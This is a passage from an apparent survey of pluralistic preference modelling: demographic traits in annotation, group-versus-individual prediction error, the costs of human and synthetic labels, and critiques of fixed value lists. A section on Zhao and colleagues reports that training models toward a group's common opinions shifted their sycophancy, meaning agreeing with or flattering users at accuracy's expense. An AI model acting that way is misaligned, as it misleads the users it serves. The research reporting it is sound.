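The last dataset is the best suited to separating lasting taste from noise, because it has many judgments from each person and many people who judged the same prompt. A researcher can measure how consistent each annotator is and then test how well age, gender or country explains that consistency.

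### The ecological fallacy

A difference between group averages does not show what any one member thinks. Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950. If 60% of younger users like short answers, a developer who gives short answers to all of them will misjudge the other 40%.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether traits help to predict individual judgments, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 US annotators on whether online comments were toxic. Their starting model processes comments with a shared language model, followed by a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's judgments. They added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or all 25- to 34-year-olds. As a control, they shuffled the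 annotators between groups while keeping group sizes the same. The shuffled groups no longer correspond to any trait, so any improvement that remains must come from the extra layer.

The table shows macro-average F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. Higher is better.

| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
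| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the score rose by a point with both real and shuffled groups. The results for education and sexual orientation were similar.

The test was demanding because the model could already learn from about 17 of each annotator's own judgments. Traits might still help with people whose judgments the model has never seen, as is usually the case with new chatbot users. The researchers also tested only one trait at a time and note that being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

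### Profiles that act as names

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, addressed both points. They combined five datasets in which US annotators had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels in total. They trained Llama 3 8B, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model, to predict each annotator's label. The input was the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; or the text with both.

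When the test used new texts from annotators seen in training, adding the four traits improved the predictions a little, and adding the annotator's ID improved them much more. Adding traits on top of the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators not seen in training, neither traits nor IDs gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. Traits should have helped there if the model had learned how they relate to judgments, although an ID can't help with a new annotator.

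To find out where the earlier gain came from, the researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. Almost all of the gain was for annotators with a unique combination. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits but nothing reliable about other women who fit the description. Developers can therefore overestimate the value of profile labels if they test a reward model on new prompts but the same people.

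The annotators judged tweets, emails, comments and conversations, so the lack of variety in language models' responses probably does not explain most of these results. However, judging whether an email is polite differs from choosing the better of two answers, so the finding may not fully apply to such choices. The experiment also included demographic prompting, in which a developer describes a person's traits in the prompt and has a model answer as that person would. Without further training, Llama 3 predicted individual annotators' judgments poorly, and adding their traits to the prompt had inconsistent effects.

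### Better predictions for groups than for individuals

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that such results understate the value of traits because they measure individual predictions. They divide a person's judgment of a text into three parts:

judgment = general baseline + shift associated with the person's traits + individual remainder

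A model that knows the traits can estimate the shift but not the remainder. If n people judge the text and their remainders are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error in predicting their average is

model error + σ²/n

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and knowing the traits reduces the model error from 0.010 to 0.005. For one person, the total error falls from 0.260 to 0.255, a 2% improvement that would be easy to miss. For the average of 50 people, it falls by a third, from 0.015 to 0.010. The traits reduce the error by 0.005 in both cases, but averaging over 50 people cuts the noise from 0.25 to 0.005.

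Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of offensiveness and safety judgments. Some models received only the text. Others also received the annotator's traits, and a third group had to reason about how those traits might affect the judgment before answering. The table shows average results for models the researchers only prompted and for models they also trained.

| Measure | Text only | With traits | With traits and reasoning |
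|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, accuracy (prompted) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individuals, accuracy (trained) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, squared error (prompted) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, squared error (trained) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population, squared error (prompted) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Population, squared error (trained) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Traits did not improve individual predictions, but they reduced the error for groups, and reduced it more for the whole population. Some of this improvement may come simply from more varied answers. A model that receives only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its predicted share of people who find the text offensive will be near 0% or 100%, even when people are divided. Adding profiles makes the answers vary, which can bring that share closer to an even split whether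 or not the predictions for individual annotators are correct. Shuffling the profiles between annotators, as in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, would show how much of the improvement depends on the actual traits.

In the same datasets, a single trait explained little. No trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text, and in two of the three datasets the maximum was 2.6% or less. If two groups are the same size and answers split 50/50 overall, 6.2% means that one group says yes 62% of the time and the other 38%. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

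### Choosing traits for each question

Which traits are relevant may depend on the question. Religion could matter for a question about abortion and hardly at all for one about recipes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, built this into a method for predicting how a country's population would answer a survey question, without using any survey answers for training:

1. A language model selects the relevant traits from education, religion and ethnicity. Age and gender are always on the list.
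2. The method combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. The language model removes implausible combinations.
3. For each group, the model writes a fictional person and then several different points of view that such a person might hold.
4. It predicts a distribution of answers for each point of view. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

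The researchers compared the predictions with real survey results for 2,088 questions in 131 countries. They measured the error with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their method reduced the error by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one model for each broad community.

They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On questions about health and the environment, replacing the selected traits with a fixed list worsened results the most for all four language models tested. On the full set of questions, writing only one point of view per group worsened results the most. The second result fits the evidence from individual annotators, since people with the same profile differ too much for one opinion to represent them.

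Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size. This is a reason for caution, because correct weights should work best if the predictions for each group are accurate. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, and their size estimates assume that traits such as religion and education are independent.

### Training on a group's most common answer

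Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, studied what else changes when a developer adapts a model to one group. They used 13 groups' answers to US opinion surveys, with each group defined by political party, gender, education, income or marital status. For each question, they created training pairs in which the preferred response expressed the group's most common answer. They adapted four language models to each group in three ways: by naming the group in the prompt, by training on the preferred responses alone, and by DPO on the pairs.

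Prompting had little effect. On questions where groups differ in their most common answer, a prompted model chose the intended group's answer 30.2% of the time and the other groups' answers 28.2% of the time. With DPO, the figures were 40.6% and 28.0%. DPO moved models towards the intended group, but they still missed its most common answer most of the time.

Every group gained from DPO, but the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups widened on every trait, clearly so for political party, gender and marital status. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before DPO, and the gap roughly doubled. They matched men better than women before DPO, but women gained about three times as much and ended up better matched.

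Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Their tests included whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged and whether it sides with someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The prompts contained no information about the group, but sycophancy still changed. The changes differed by group and by test, and increases on some tests cancelled out decreases on others in the average. A developer who checks only whether the model's opinions match the group's would miss these changes.

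Training on a group's most common answer also builds the ecological fallacy into the data. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, every training pair will favour the first, which 60% of the group did not choose. Zhao and colleagues state that they do not try to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. A reward model trained this way would replace an average over everyone with each group's most common view, and would still serve members who disagree with that view poorly.

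### Errors that cancel out in the population

A model can match a population perfectly and be wrong about every group in it. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. The model has the two groups the wrong way round:

| | People who choose A | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
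| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Population | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The population share is a weighted average of the group shares, so an error in one group can offset the opposite error in another. Measured only on the population share, this model would score the same as one that always predicts 50%. Its expected loss when predicting individual choices would be 1.92 bits per comparison, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 50%.

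The example is hypothetical, but Kirk and colleagues found a milder case in PRISM. They simulated letting 100 people choose one language model for everyone in their US sample. When all 100 were White, the average rating across the whole sample tended to be higher than when the 100 were representative, even though non-White participants were worse off.

Wu and colleagues checked for such errors by using individual survey records to calculate the actual answers for 724,395 combinations of question and group. For one language model, the average error was 0.267 for these groups and 0.211 for whole countries. Writing several points of view per group reduced both errors by about 30%, so the improvement at country level did not come only from mistakes that cancelled out. The error may be higher for groups partly because a national survey can include very few people with a given combination of age,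 gender, education and religion.

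## Cost measurements and fixed-budget comparisons

To measure the preferences of a small group, a researcher has to pay more of its members to answer. Recording more attributes also costs money, so the two compete for the same budget. Annotators' pay for a labelled dataset comes to

C = (w / 3600) · N · m · Σ_k t_k / (1 − d)

N is the number of items (responses or pairs of responses) in the finished dataset, and m is the number of annotators per item whose labels pass quality control. A label for attribute k takes t_k seconds, and w is the hourly wage. Quality control discards a share d of the labels, so a project that discards half pays for twice as many as it keeps. The formula leaves out recruitment, training and management.

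### How long attribute labels take

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, timed annotators who compared 194 pairs of computer-generated images. In one task, annotators chose the image they preferred. In eight separate tasks, they chose the image that was brighter, funnier, more distorted and so on. Three people judged each pair and could answer "unsure". The last column of the table gives the average time divided by the share of answers in which annotators chose an image.

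| Question | Seconds per answer | "Unsure" | Seconds per definite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
| More distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
| More chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| More captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| More photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| More disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Brighter | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| More visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
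| Funnier | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

The eight attribute questions took 186.4 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long as the overall question. A developer with $10,000 who pays $15 an hour can buy 2.4 million seconds of work. With one annotator per pair and no discarded labels, this covers about 45,500 overall judgments, or eight attribute labels on 12,900 pairs. If the developer keeps three annotators' labels per pair and discards half of all labels, roughly as HelpSteer2 did, the same budget covers overall judgments on 7,600 pairs or attribute labels on 2,100. Fitting weights to the attributes also requires an overall choice for each pair, which raises the time to 239 seconds and reduces the 2,100 pairs to 1,700.

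The question of which image was funnier was the quickest to answer, at 12.8 seconds, but also the least informative. Annotators almost always answered "unsure", so each definite choice took about 15 minutes of paid work. An "unsure" answer shows that two images are similar on that attribute, but a developer doesn't need hundreds of these answers to learn that few of the images are funny. A small pilot could identify attributes like this before the main collection.

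Collecting all eight labels in one sitting would probably take less than 186 seconds, because annotators would study the images only once. The saving could be larger for text. If reading two answers takes a minute and each judgment takes five seconds, an overall verdict takes 65 seconds and eight attribute labels take 100 seconds, about 1.5 times as long. The disadvantage is that one person's scores can influence each other, which may partly explain why correctness and helpfulness were almost the same measurement in HelpSteer2.

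### The cost of covering subgroups

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a group prefers the short necklace answer, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The required number of people is largest when the group is evenly split:

n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Five yes-or-no traits, such as being over 40 or having a degree, divide the population into 2⁵ = 32 cells. At 385 judgments per cell, a single question needs 32 × 385 = 12,320 judgments. At 52.7 seconds each and $15 an hour, these cost about $2,700. Collecting eight attribute labels instead of an overall choice raises the cost to about $9,600, nearly the whole budget from the previous example. Halving the margin of error would quadruple either cost.

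Recruitment adds to this, because some combinations of traits are rare. If each of five traits applies to 20% of people and the traits are independent, 0.032% of the population has all five. A recruiter would have to screen about 1.2 million people to find 385 such people.

Existing datasets fall far short of this coverage. Even the Community Alignment Dataset, with 10 or more people for some of its prompts, cannot show how 32 groups would answer a given question.

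Developers can collect fewer judgments if they only want the separate effect of each trait. If each trait divides the sample in half, 770 people, a sixteenth of the full number, are enough to put 385 on each side of every trait. But this approach cannot reveal a preference that appears only in a combination of traits, for example among older graduates but not among other older people or other graduates.

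Attribute labels also save money by letting a developer combine judgments about different prompts. Suppose annotators score 1,000 pairs of responses on eight attributes, with three annotators per pair, which takes 155 hours. The developer then collects 385 overall choices from each of the 32 cells, spread over the 1,000 pairs, taking another 180 hours. At $15 an hour, the total is about $5,000. Directly measuring every cell's preference on all 1,000 pairs would take 12.3 million judgments and cost about $2.7 million.

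A few hundred choices can be enough to estimate eight weights for a cell, and the weights then predict its preferences on all 1,000 pairs. This saving depends on the group formula's assumptions that all cells agree on the attribute scores, that each cell keeps the same weights across prompts, and that the list includes every attribute important to any cell. If any of these assumptions fails, the cheaper design gives precise estimates of the wrong quantities.

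### Attribute scores and overall scores at the same cost

Collins and colleagues tested whether attribute scores are worth their cost for training reward models. They used about 5,000 images that two text-to-image systems had generated from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a particular use (a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide). The researchers averaged each image's ratings into one overall score and converted it to "good" or "bad".

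They then compared two designs. The first predicts the overall score directly from the image and the prompt. The second, called a concept bottleneck model, is a multi-attribute reward model with one fixed set of weights. The researchers used up to 12 attributes: the eight from the timing study and four that measured whether the image matched the objects, properties, actions and relations in the prompt. Both designs learned from the same human ratings, but the second also learned from attribute scores.

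The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better when the two designs had the same number of training images, and its lead was larger at equal cost. For the cost comparison, the researchers assumed that an attribute label costs as much as an overall one, although the average attribute label took less than half as long in their timing study. Correcting this would narrow the gap in cost but not reverse the result, since the direct model was also ahead with equal numbers of images.

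The second design did worse despite having more information during training. One likely reason is that it bases the reward on at most 12 numbers per image. If people liked an image for its composition, and composition is not one of the listed attributes, the direct model can learn this from the overall ratings but the bottleneck model mostly cannot. The result is therefore stronger evidence against basing the reward only on a short list of attributes than against collecting attribute scores at all.

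The direct model's lead also disappeared in a more practical test, where its better predictions of the original ratings did not lead to visibly better images. Both models scored new images from another generator, and the researchers selected the 194 pairs described above, in which one image had a high score from the direct model and the other from the bottleneck model. Annotators preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the bottleneck model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

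In a second experiment, the researchers chose which attributes determined the overall score by replacing the human ratings with a decision tree. The tree checks whether an image is photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, and labels it good or bad. A bottleneck model that learned these three attributes outperformed the direct model. Adding the other image attributes made little difference, so in a real project the money spent labelling them would have been wasted.

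The model's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers left out the three attributes and trained it only on the others. The model put weight on the nearest substitutes, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling", but these did not provide enough of the missing information. This experiment parallels the earlier proof about unlisted attributes.

Both experiments cover only images. The attribute scores for training came from AI models that answered questions such as "is the image distorted?", so errors in those scores may have worsened the bottleneck model's performance in the first experiment. The researchers also tried only one bottleneck design, and they didn't retrain the systems that convert images and text into numbers.

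The first experiment is also limited as evidence about recovering group preferences, because the researchers averaged over the purposes an image might serve before training. Someone may want a photorealistic owl on a slide and a cartoonish one on a T-shirt. The experiment therefore tested whether attributes help to predict an average. The main reason for collecting attributes is to predict how preferences differ between purposes or people, which it did not test.

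### The price of human and model labels

Language models can supply much cheaper labels, which would remove most of these trade-offs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-generated preference data bought with the same budget. They estimated that one human-labelled comparison cost $1.30. A synthetic one cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

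The human price is a rough estimate based on a 2022 project in which paid workers tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers. Labour cost at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation. The cost formula gives a similar $1.32 for an overall judgment, assuming three annotators, half the labels discarded and a wage of $15. Under the same assumptions, eight attribute labels would cost $4.66 per pair. Banerjee and colleagues repeated their analysis with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their main conclusions did not change.

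Judging accounted for almost all of the cost of the synthetic data. A small language model wrote the conversations and two candidate answers for about $16. A larger one then judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decided the winner. The judging cost $1,053 for about 105,000 pairs. Repeating the process for eight attributes would cost about $0.08 per pair, still far less than one human verdict costs.

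The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, with budgets from $100 to $1,000. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. For human data, they also tested a budget of $13,000, which buys 10,000 comparisons. They measured success by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

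With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, then results levelled off or declined. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data from HelpSteer3 had little effect up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data.

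Dividing $13,000 between the two sources didn't help either. The average result was almost always worse than that of the better source alone. The human and synthetic examples in these mixtures were unrelated, so paying people to correct the synthetic labels most likely to be wrong might still help.

Human datasets also differed greatly in usefulness. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left models worse than before, while training on HelpSteer3, whose annotators had followed written guidelines, steadily improved them. The price of a human label is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness unless one also knows how people produced it.

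A language model's judgments may favour systems trained on another language model's judgments, because the two models can have similar preferences. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. This supports using the judge as a stand-in for a typical reader, but 100 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The study also covers only overall preferences, so it gives no direct evidence about attribute labels or atypical readers.

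### How good cheap labels are

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reached a less favourable conclusion about labels from language models alone. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them with a combination of people and language models. In an early test, their initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs that only language models had checked raised the average by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for pairs that people had checked.

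These results are compatible with those of Banerjee and colleagues, who started with models that had no preference training. Cheap labels improved those models quickly, up to a limit. The Skywork team started with a reward model that had already learned from a small, high-quality set of preference pairs, so further pairs that only language models had checked probably contained little it had not already learned.

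The Skywork project had language models write a description for each pair of responses, covering the kind of task, the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for choosing between the responses. Human annotators then used the description to make an overall choice, rather than scoring every response on one fixed list of attributes as in HelpSteer2. Their choices raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points when annotators had only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, language models and a detailed checking procedure.

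Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced their carefully checked human labels, and separated objective pairs, such as those about factual or coding questions, from subjective ones.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
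| The same, plus similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

Language models did worst on subjective pairs, where differences between people's preferences matter most. If both responses are equally likely to win and errors are equally common in both directions, a model label that is right 63% of the time provides about 0.05 bits of information, and a human label that is right 76% of the time provides about 0.20, or about four times as much. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a human label costs as much as 127 model labels, so model labels seem to provide far more information per dollar.

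This calculation holds only if the model's mistakes are independent. Random mistakes can average out when a reward model is trained on enough examples. But if the labelling model consistently prefers longer answers, every additional label reinforces that preference in the reward model. Repeated votes don't remove the bias. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling model gave the majority verdict in 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness, but a strongly biased model would be just as consistent. Putting the answers in random order prevents the model from favouring whichever comes first, but doesn't correct a preference for length or a confident tone.

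The Skywork researchers found strong biases in early annotations by language models, especially on questions with several acceptable answers or no clearly correct one. They responded by combining verdicts from several models, which removes a bias only if the models don't share it.

Their human labels may also leave out some preferences. Annotators had to judge each pair by its listed qualities and guideline instead of their own taste. They gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure makes labels more consistent but "may not fully capture minority preferences". Writing a new attribute list for each pair avoids one weakness of a fixed set, but someone other than the annotator still decides which qualities count. A language model that reproduces 84% of the subjective labels has learned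 to apply those guidelines and may predict less accurately what people would choose without them.

### Twenty thousand human labels against 240,000 from GPT

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models to score responses on a fixed list of attributes, using either about 20,000 human-scored responses from HelpSteer2 or 240,000 GPT-scored responses from UltraFeedback. They also trained a combined model that predicts both attribute scores and an overall Bradley–Terry reward from the same internal representation. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, based on the attribute scores alone.

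| Base model and training | 20,000 human-scored responses | 240,000 GPT-scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, attribute scores only | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2B, with pairwise comparisons | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, attribute scores only | 66.0 | 76.3 |
| Mistral 7B, with pairwise comparisons | 79.9 | 80.7 |

The smaller base model was more accurate when trained on the human scores, even though there were only a twelfth as many of them as GPT scores. But training on the GPT scores left its accuracy close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and training on the human scores did not raise it much further. The larger model was ten points more accurate when trained on the GPT scores. The two datasets also have different prompts, responses and attributes, so the results cannot isolate the effect of who assigned the scores.

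Outperforming a set with twelve times as many labels also doesn't show that human labels would win at equal cost. At a price ratio of 127 to 1, the money for 20,000 human labels would buy about 2.5 million synthetic ones. GPT-4 costs more to run than the open models in Banerjee and colleagues' study, so the ratio for UltraFeedback was probably lower, but the human labels probably still cost more in total.

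The rows with pairwise comparisons suggest that combining human attribute scores with comparisons is a cheaper way to use them. The combined models in the human-score column also learned from 40,000 comparisons, and those in the GPT column from 400,000. For Mistral 7B, adding the comparisons raised accuracy with human scores by 13.9 points and almost closed the gap to the much larger GPT dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in this way on 20,000 human-scored responses and a larger set of comparisons matched ArmoRM, whose attribute scores came from 585,400 samples.

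The attribute scores also improved the overall reward. With Gemma 2B and the smaller set of comparisons, accuracy rose from 64.2% for a reward model trained on comparisons alone to 71.0% for the combined model's overall score. Unlike the bottleneck design in the image experiments, the combined model does not compute the overall reward from the attribute scores alone, so it can learn from them and still respond to qualities missing from the list. But the combined model had additional data, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether spending the same money on more comparisons would have worked as well.

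### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who can afford only some human labels can let a language model predict the rest and pay for people's answers where the predictions are probably wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. WAPA starts with a written profile of each person and a pool of comparisons that the person could judge.

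The first step is to estimate how much error each human label would remove. A small language model reads the profile and predicts the probability p that the person will prefer the first response. Three stronger models make the same prediction, and their average is μ. The estimated squared error of the small model is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives a 90% chance that someone will choose the short necklace answer, while the stronger models average 30%, s is 0.57. If all the models give 50%, s is 0.25, and if all give 90%, it is 0.09. The method would therefore pay first for the label in the case where the models disagree, whereas selecting the small model's least certain prediction would pick the 50% case.

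The second step is to decide how much an improvement for each person counts. The value of a label for person i is approximately proportional to

s · w_i · (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

U_i is 1 minus the average squared error of the current labels for person i, so it is higher when the labels represent that person better. The weight w_i gives priority to members of a group the developer has chosen. ρ determines how much extra priority goes to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. At ρ = 1, they get none. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with a U_i of 0.75 is worth about twice as much as an equally informative one for someone with a U_i of 0.90.

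WAPA selects the most valuable label, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget is spent. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best selection according to the estimated values, but not that those estimates are right.

The tests of the method used role-play datasets and a budget that covered 20% of the labels. The table shows the average U, as a percentage, for the collection of African profiles. The priority group is a random tenth of the people.

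| Labels bought | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Least certain predictions | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Random selection removed a fifth of the error, as expected, since it replaced a fifth of the labels with correct ones. WAPA with equal weights removed almost half. Doubling the weight of the priority group, a tenth of the people, and setting ρ to −5 then improved that group's result by four points, with little loss for everyone else. Doubling the weight but leaving ρ at 1 gave the group more than a third of the budget. The group gained another few points, but the average for everyone else fell.

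The researchers also trained language models on the resulting mixture of bought and predicted labels. With the priority settings, training on the mixture closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction accuracy between training on predicted labels alone and training on the dataset's own labels for every comparison. The range includes tests on people whose labels were never available to buy.

For these tests, the researchers revealed labels already in the datasets rather than collecting new ones from people, and the role-play preferences were synthetic. They also tested the selection method, but not the training, on survey questions from OpinionQA. In a small evaluation, 13 human raters ranked responses by how well they suited a given profile. They ranked WAPA's above those from random selection, but they were not the people described in the profiles.

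Real annotation would be harder. The method treats each bought label as correct, but a member of either necklace group would repeat an earlier choice only 82% of the time. It also assumes that every label costs the same, although members of rare groups are more expensive to recruit.

The problem is more serious when all the language models mispredict a group's preferences in the same way. If they all predict a 90% chance that members will choose the short answer, but the true figure is 10%, the estimated error is 0.09 and the actual error is 0.73. WAPA would then spend little on the people whose labels would be most useful. A developer could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen people and comparisons, since the answers would reveal errors that the models share.

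## Arguments against a fixed list of values, and interviews as a reply

A larger budget pays for more scores, but someone still has to decide which qualities annotators will score. Critics of fixed attribute sets raise four objections, each of which calls for a different remedy: the list leaves things out, its words mean different things to different people, some values can't be weighed on a common scale, and people may not have settled preferences to record.

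### Values missing from the list

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that people who take on a new role develop values specific to it. Medicine, for example, has its own values of bedside manner and informed consent. HelpSteer2 has no scale for informed consent, so two medical answers could have identical scores even if one explains the patient's options and the other presses for a single treatment. A reward model based only on those scores would predict a 50% chance that any group of readers prefers the first answer, by the earlier proof about unlisted attributes.

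Annotators can also miss a value because they score too little of a conversation at a time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward assigned step by step cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise. Suppose a chatbot agrees not to reveal the solution to a puzzle and then reveals it ten messages later. An annotator who sees only the last question and answer may give the answer full marks. Adding "keeps promises" to the list would help only if annotators also read the earlier messages.

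### One word for several standards

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the second objection with three descriptions of honesty. One person qualifies statements according to the strength of the evidence. Another tries to prevent misunderstandings and invites the listener's view. A third speaks in a way that feels authentic, even when that is difficult.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a novel and gets the answer "It is dull, and no publisher will take it." The person who values authenticity might give this 4 out of 4 for honesty, while the person who cares about evidence might give it 1 because the forecast is too confident. The average, 2.5, matches neither person's judgement. Giving the two people different weights would not fix this, because the group formula would still use one honesty score for both. Similar differences in how people understand an attribute may partly explain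 why men and women in the US–German survey rated the same responses differently for toxicity.

Philosophers call words such as "honest" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that applying such a concept can take several steps of reasoning. To judge whether an answer is helpful, an annotator has to work out what the person wanted to achieve and whether the answer brought them closer to it. Two annotators who infer different goals will give different scores even if they share a definition of helpfulness.

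### Values with no fixed exchange rate

A weighted sum sets a rate at which one quality compensates for another. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, two extra points of brevity always make up for one lost point of correctness. People may have no such rate for the choice Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which option is better and still not consider them equally good.

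Offering a small bonus can distinguish an indifferent person from a torn one. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving should decide the choice, but a person torn between freedom and security will probably remain torn. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this difference, because one reward must be higher than the other or equal to it. Forced choices cannot reveal it either, since both people have to pick something.

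Other people may refuse to make a particular trade, such as accepting a false statement in exchange for any amount of humour. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, a weighted sum can reproduce this rule by giving correctness more than four times the weight of humour, because a one-point lead in correctness then outweighs the largest possible lead in humour. This fails when a model predicts fractional scores. With weights of 5 for correctness and 1 for humour, a 0.1-point lead in correctness adds 0.5 to the total, which is less than the 1 added by a one-point lead in humour.

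Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. The second stage can leave some pairs of options unranked. They also accept that people usually know how to weigh their values in narrow settings such as buying groceries or doing maths homework, and one of their examples is weighing correctness against verbosity. Their objection is therefore weak against most uses of HelpSteer2's attributes, but much stronger against a single set of weights for a chatbot that also advises people on whether to emigrate.

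### Preferences formed while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue in *The Construction of Preference* (2006) that people often work out what they prefer while answering a question, so the form of the question can change the result. In their best-known experiments, people tended to choose the gamble they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. If people judge chatbot answers in a similar way, attribute ratings and pairwise comparisons could imply different weights for the same person, even one who answered both carefully.

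Preferences can also change after the session. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who learn new facts, adapt to what is available to them, or practise an art form to appreciate it better. When the change comes from learning facts, a developer could aim for what the person would want if better informed. This does not work when the values themselves change, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. A system trained to satisfy current preferences may also learn to shift them.

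### The case for a short list

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz offers the best-known evidence that a short list of values can cover a great deal. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), he proposed ten broad values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and tested the theory with surveys in 20 countries. He argued that the same values recur across cultures but people rank them differently. The group formula rests on a similar assumption, that everyone shares the attributes and only the weights differ.

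But Schwartz studied the principles that guide people's lives, and these are too general to determine which of two chatbot answers is better. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a Christian girl who asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. "Tradition" alone does not determine the answer. People they interviewed gave more precise criteria, such as helping her find someone with more life experience or see her life through the eyes of an older person. Even if a list of values is universal, whoever applies it must still decide most of what those values mean in a particular case.

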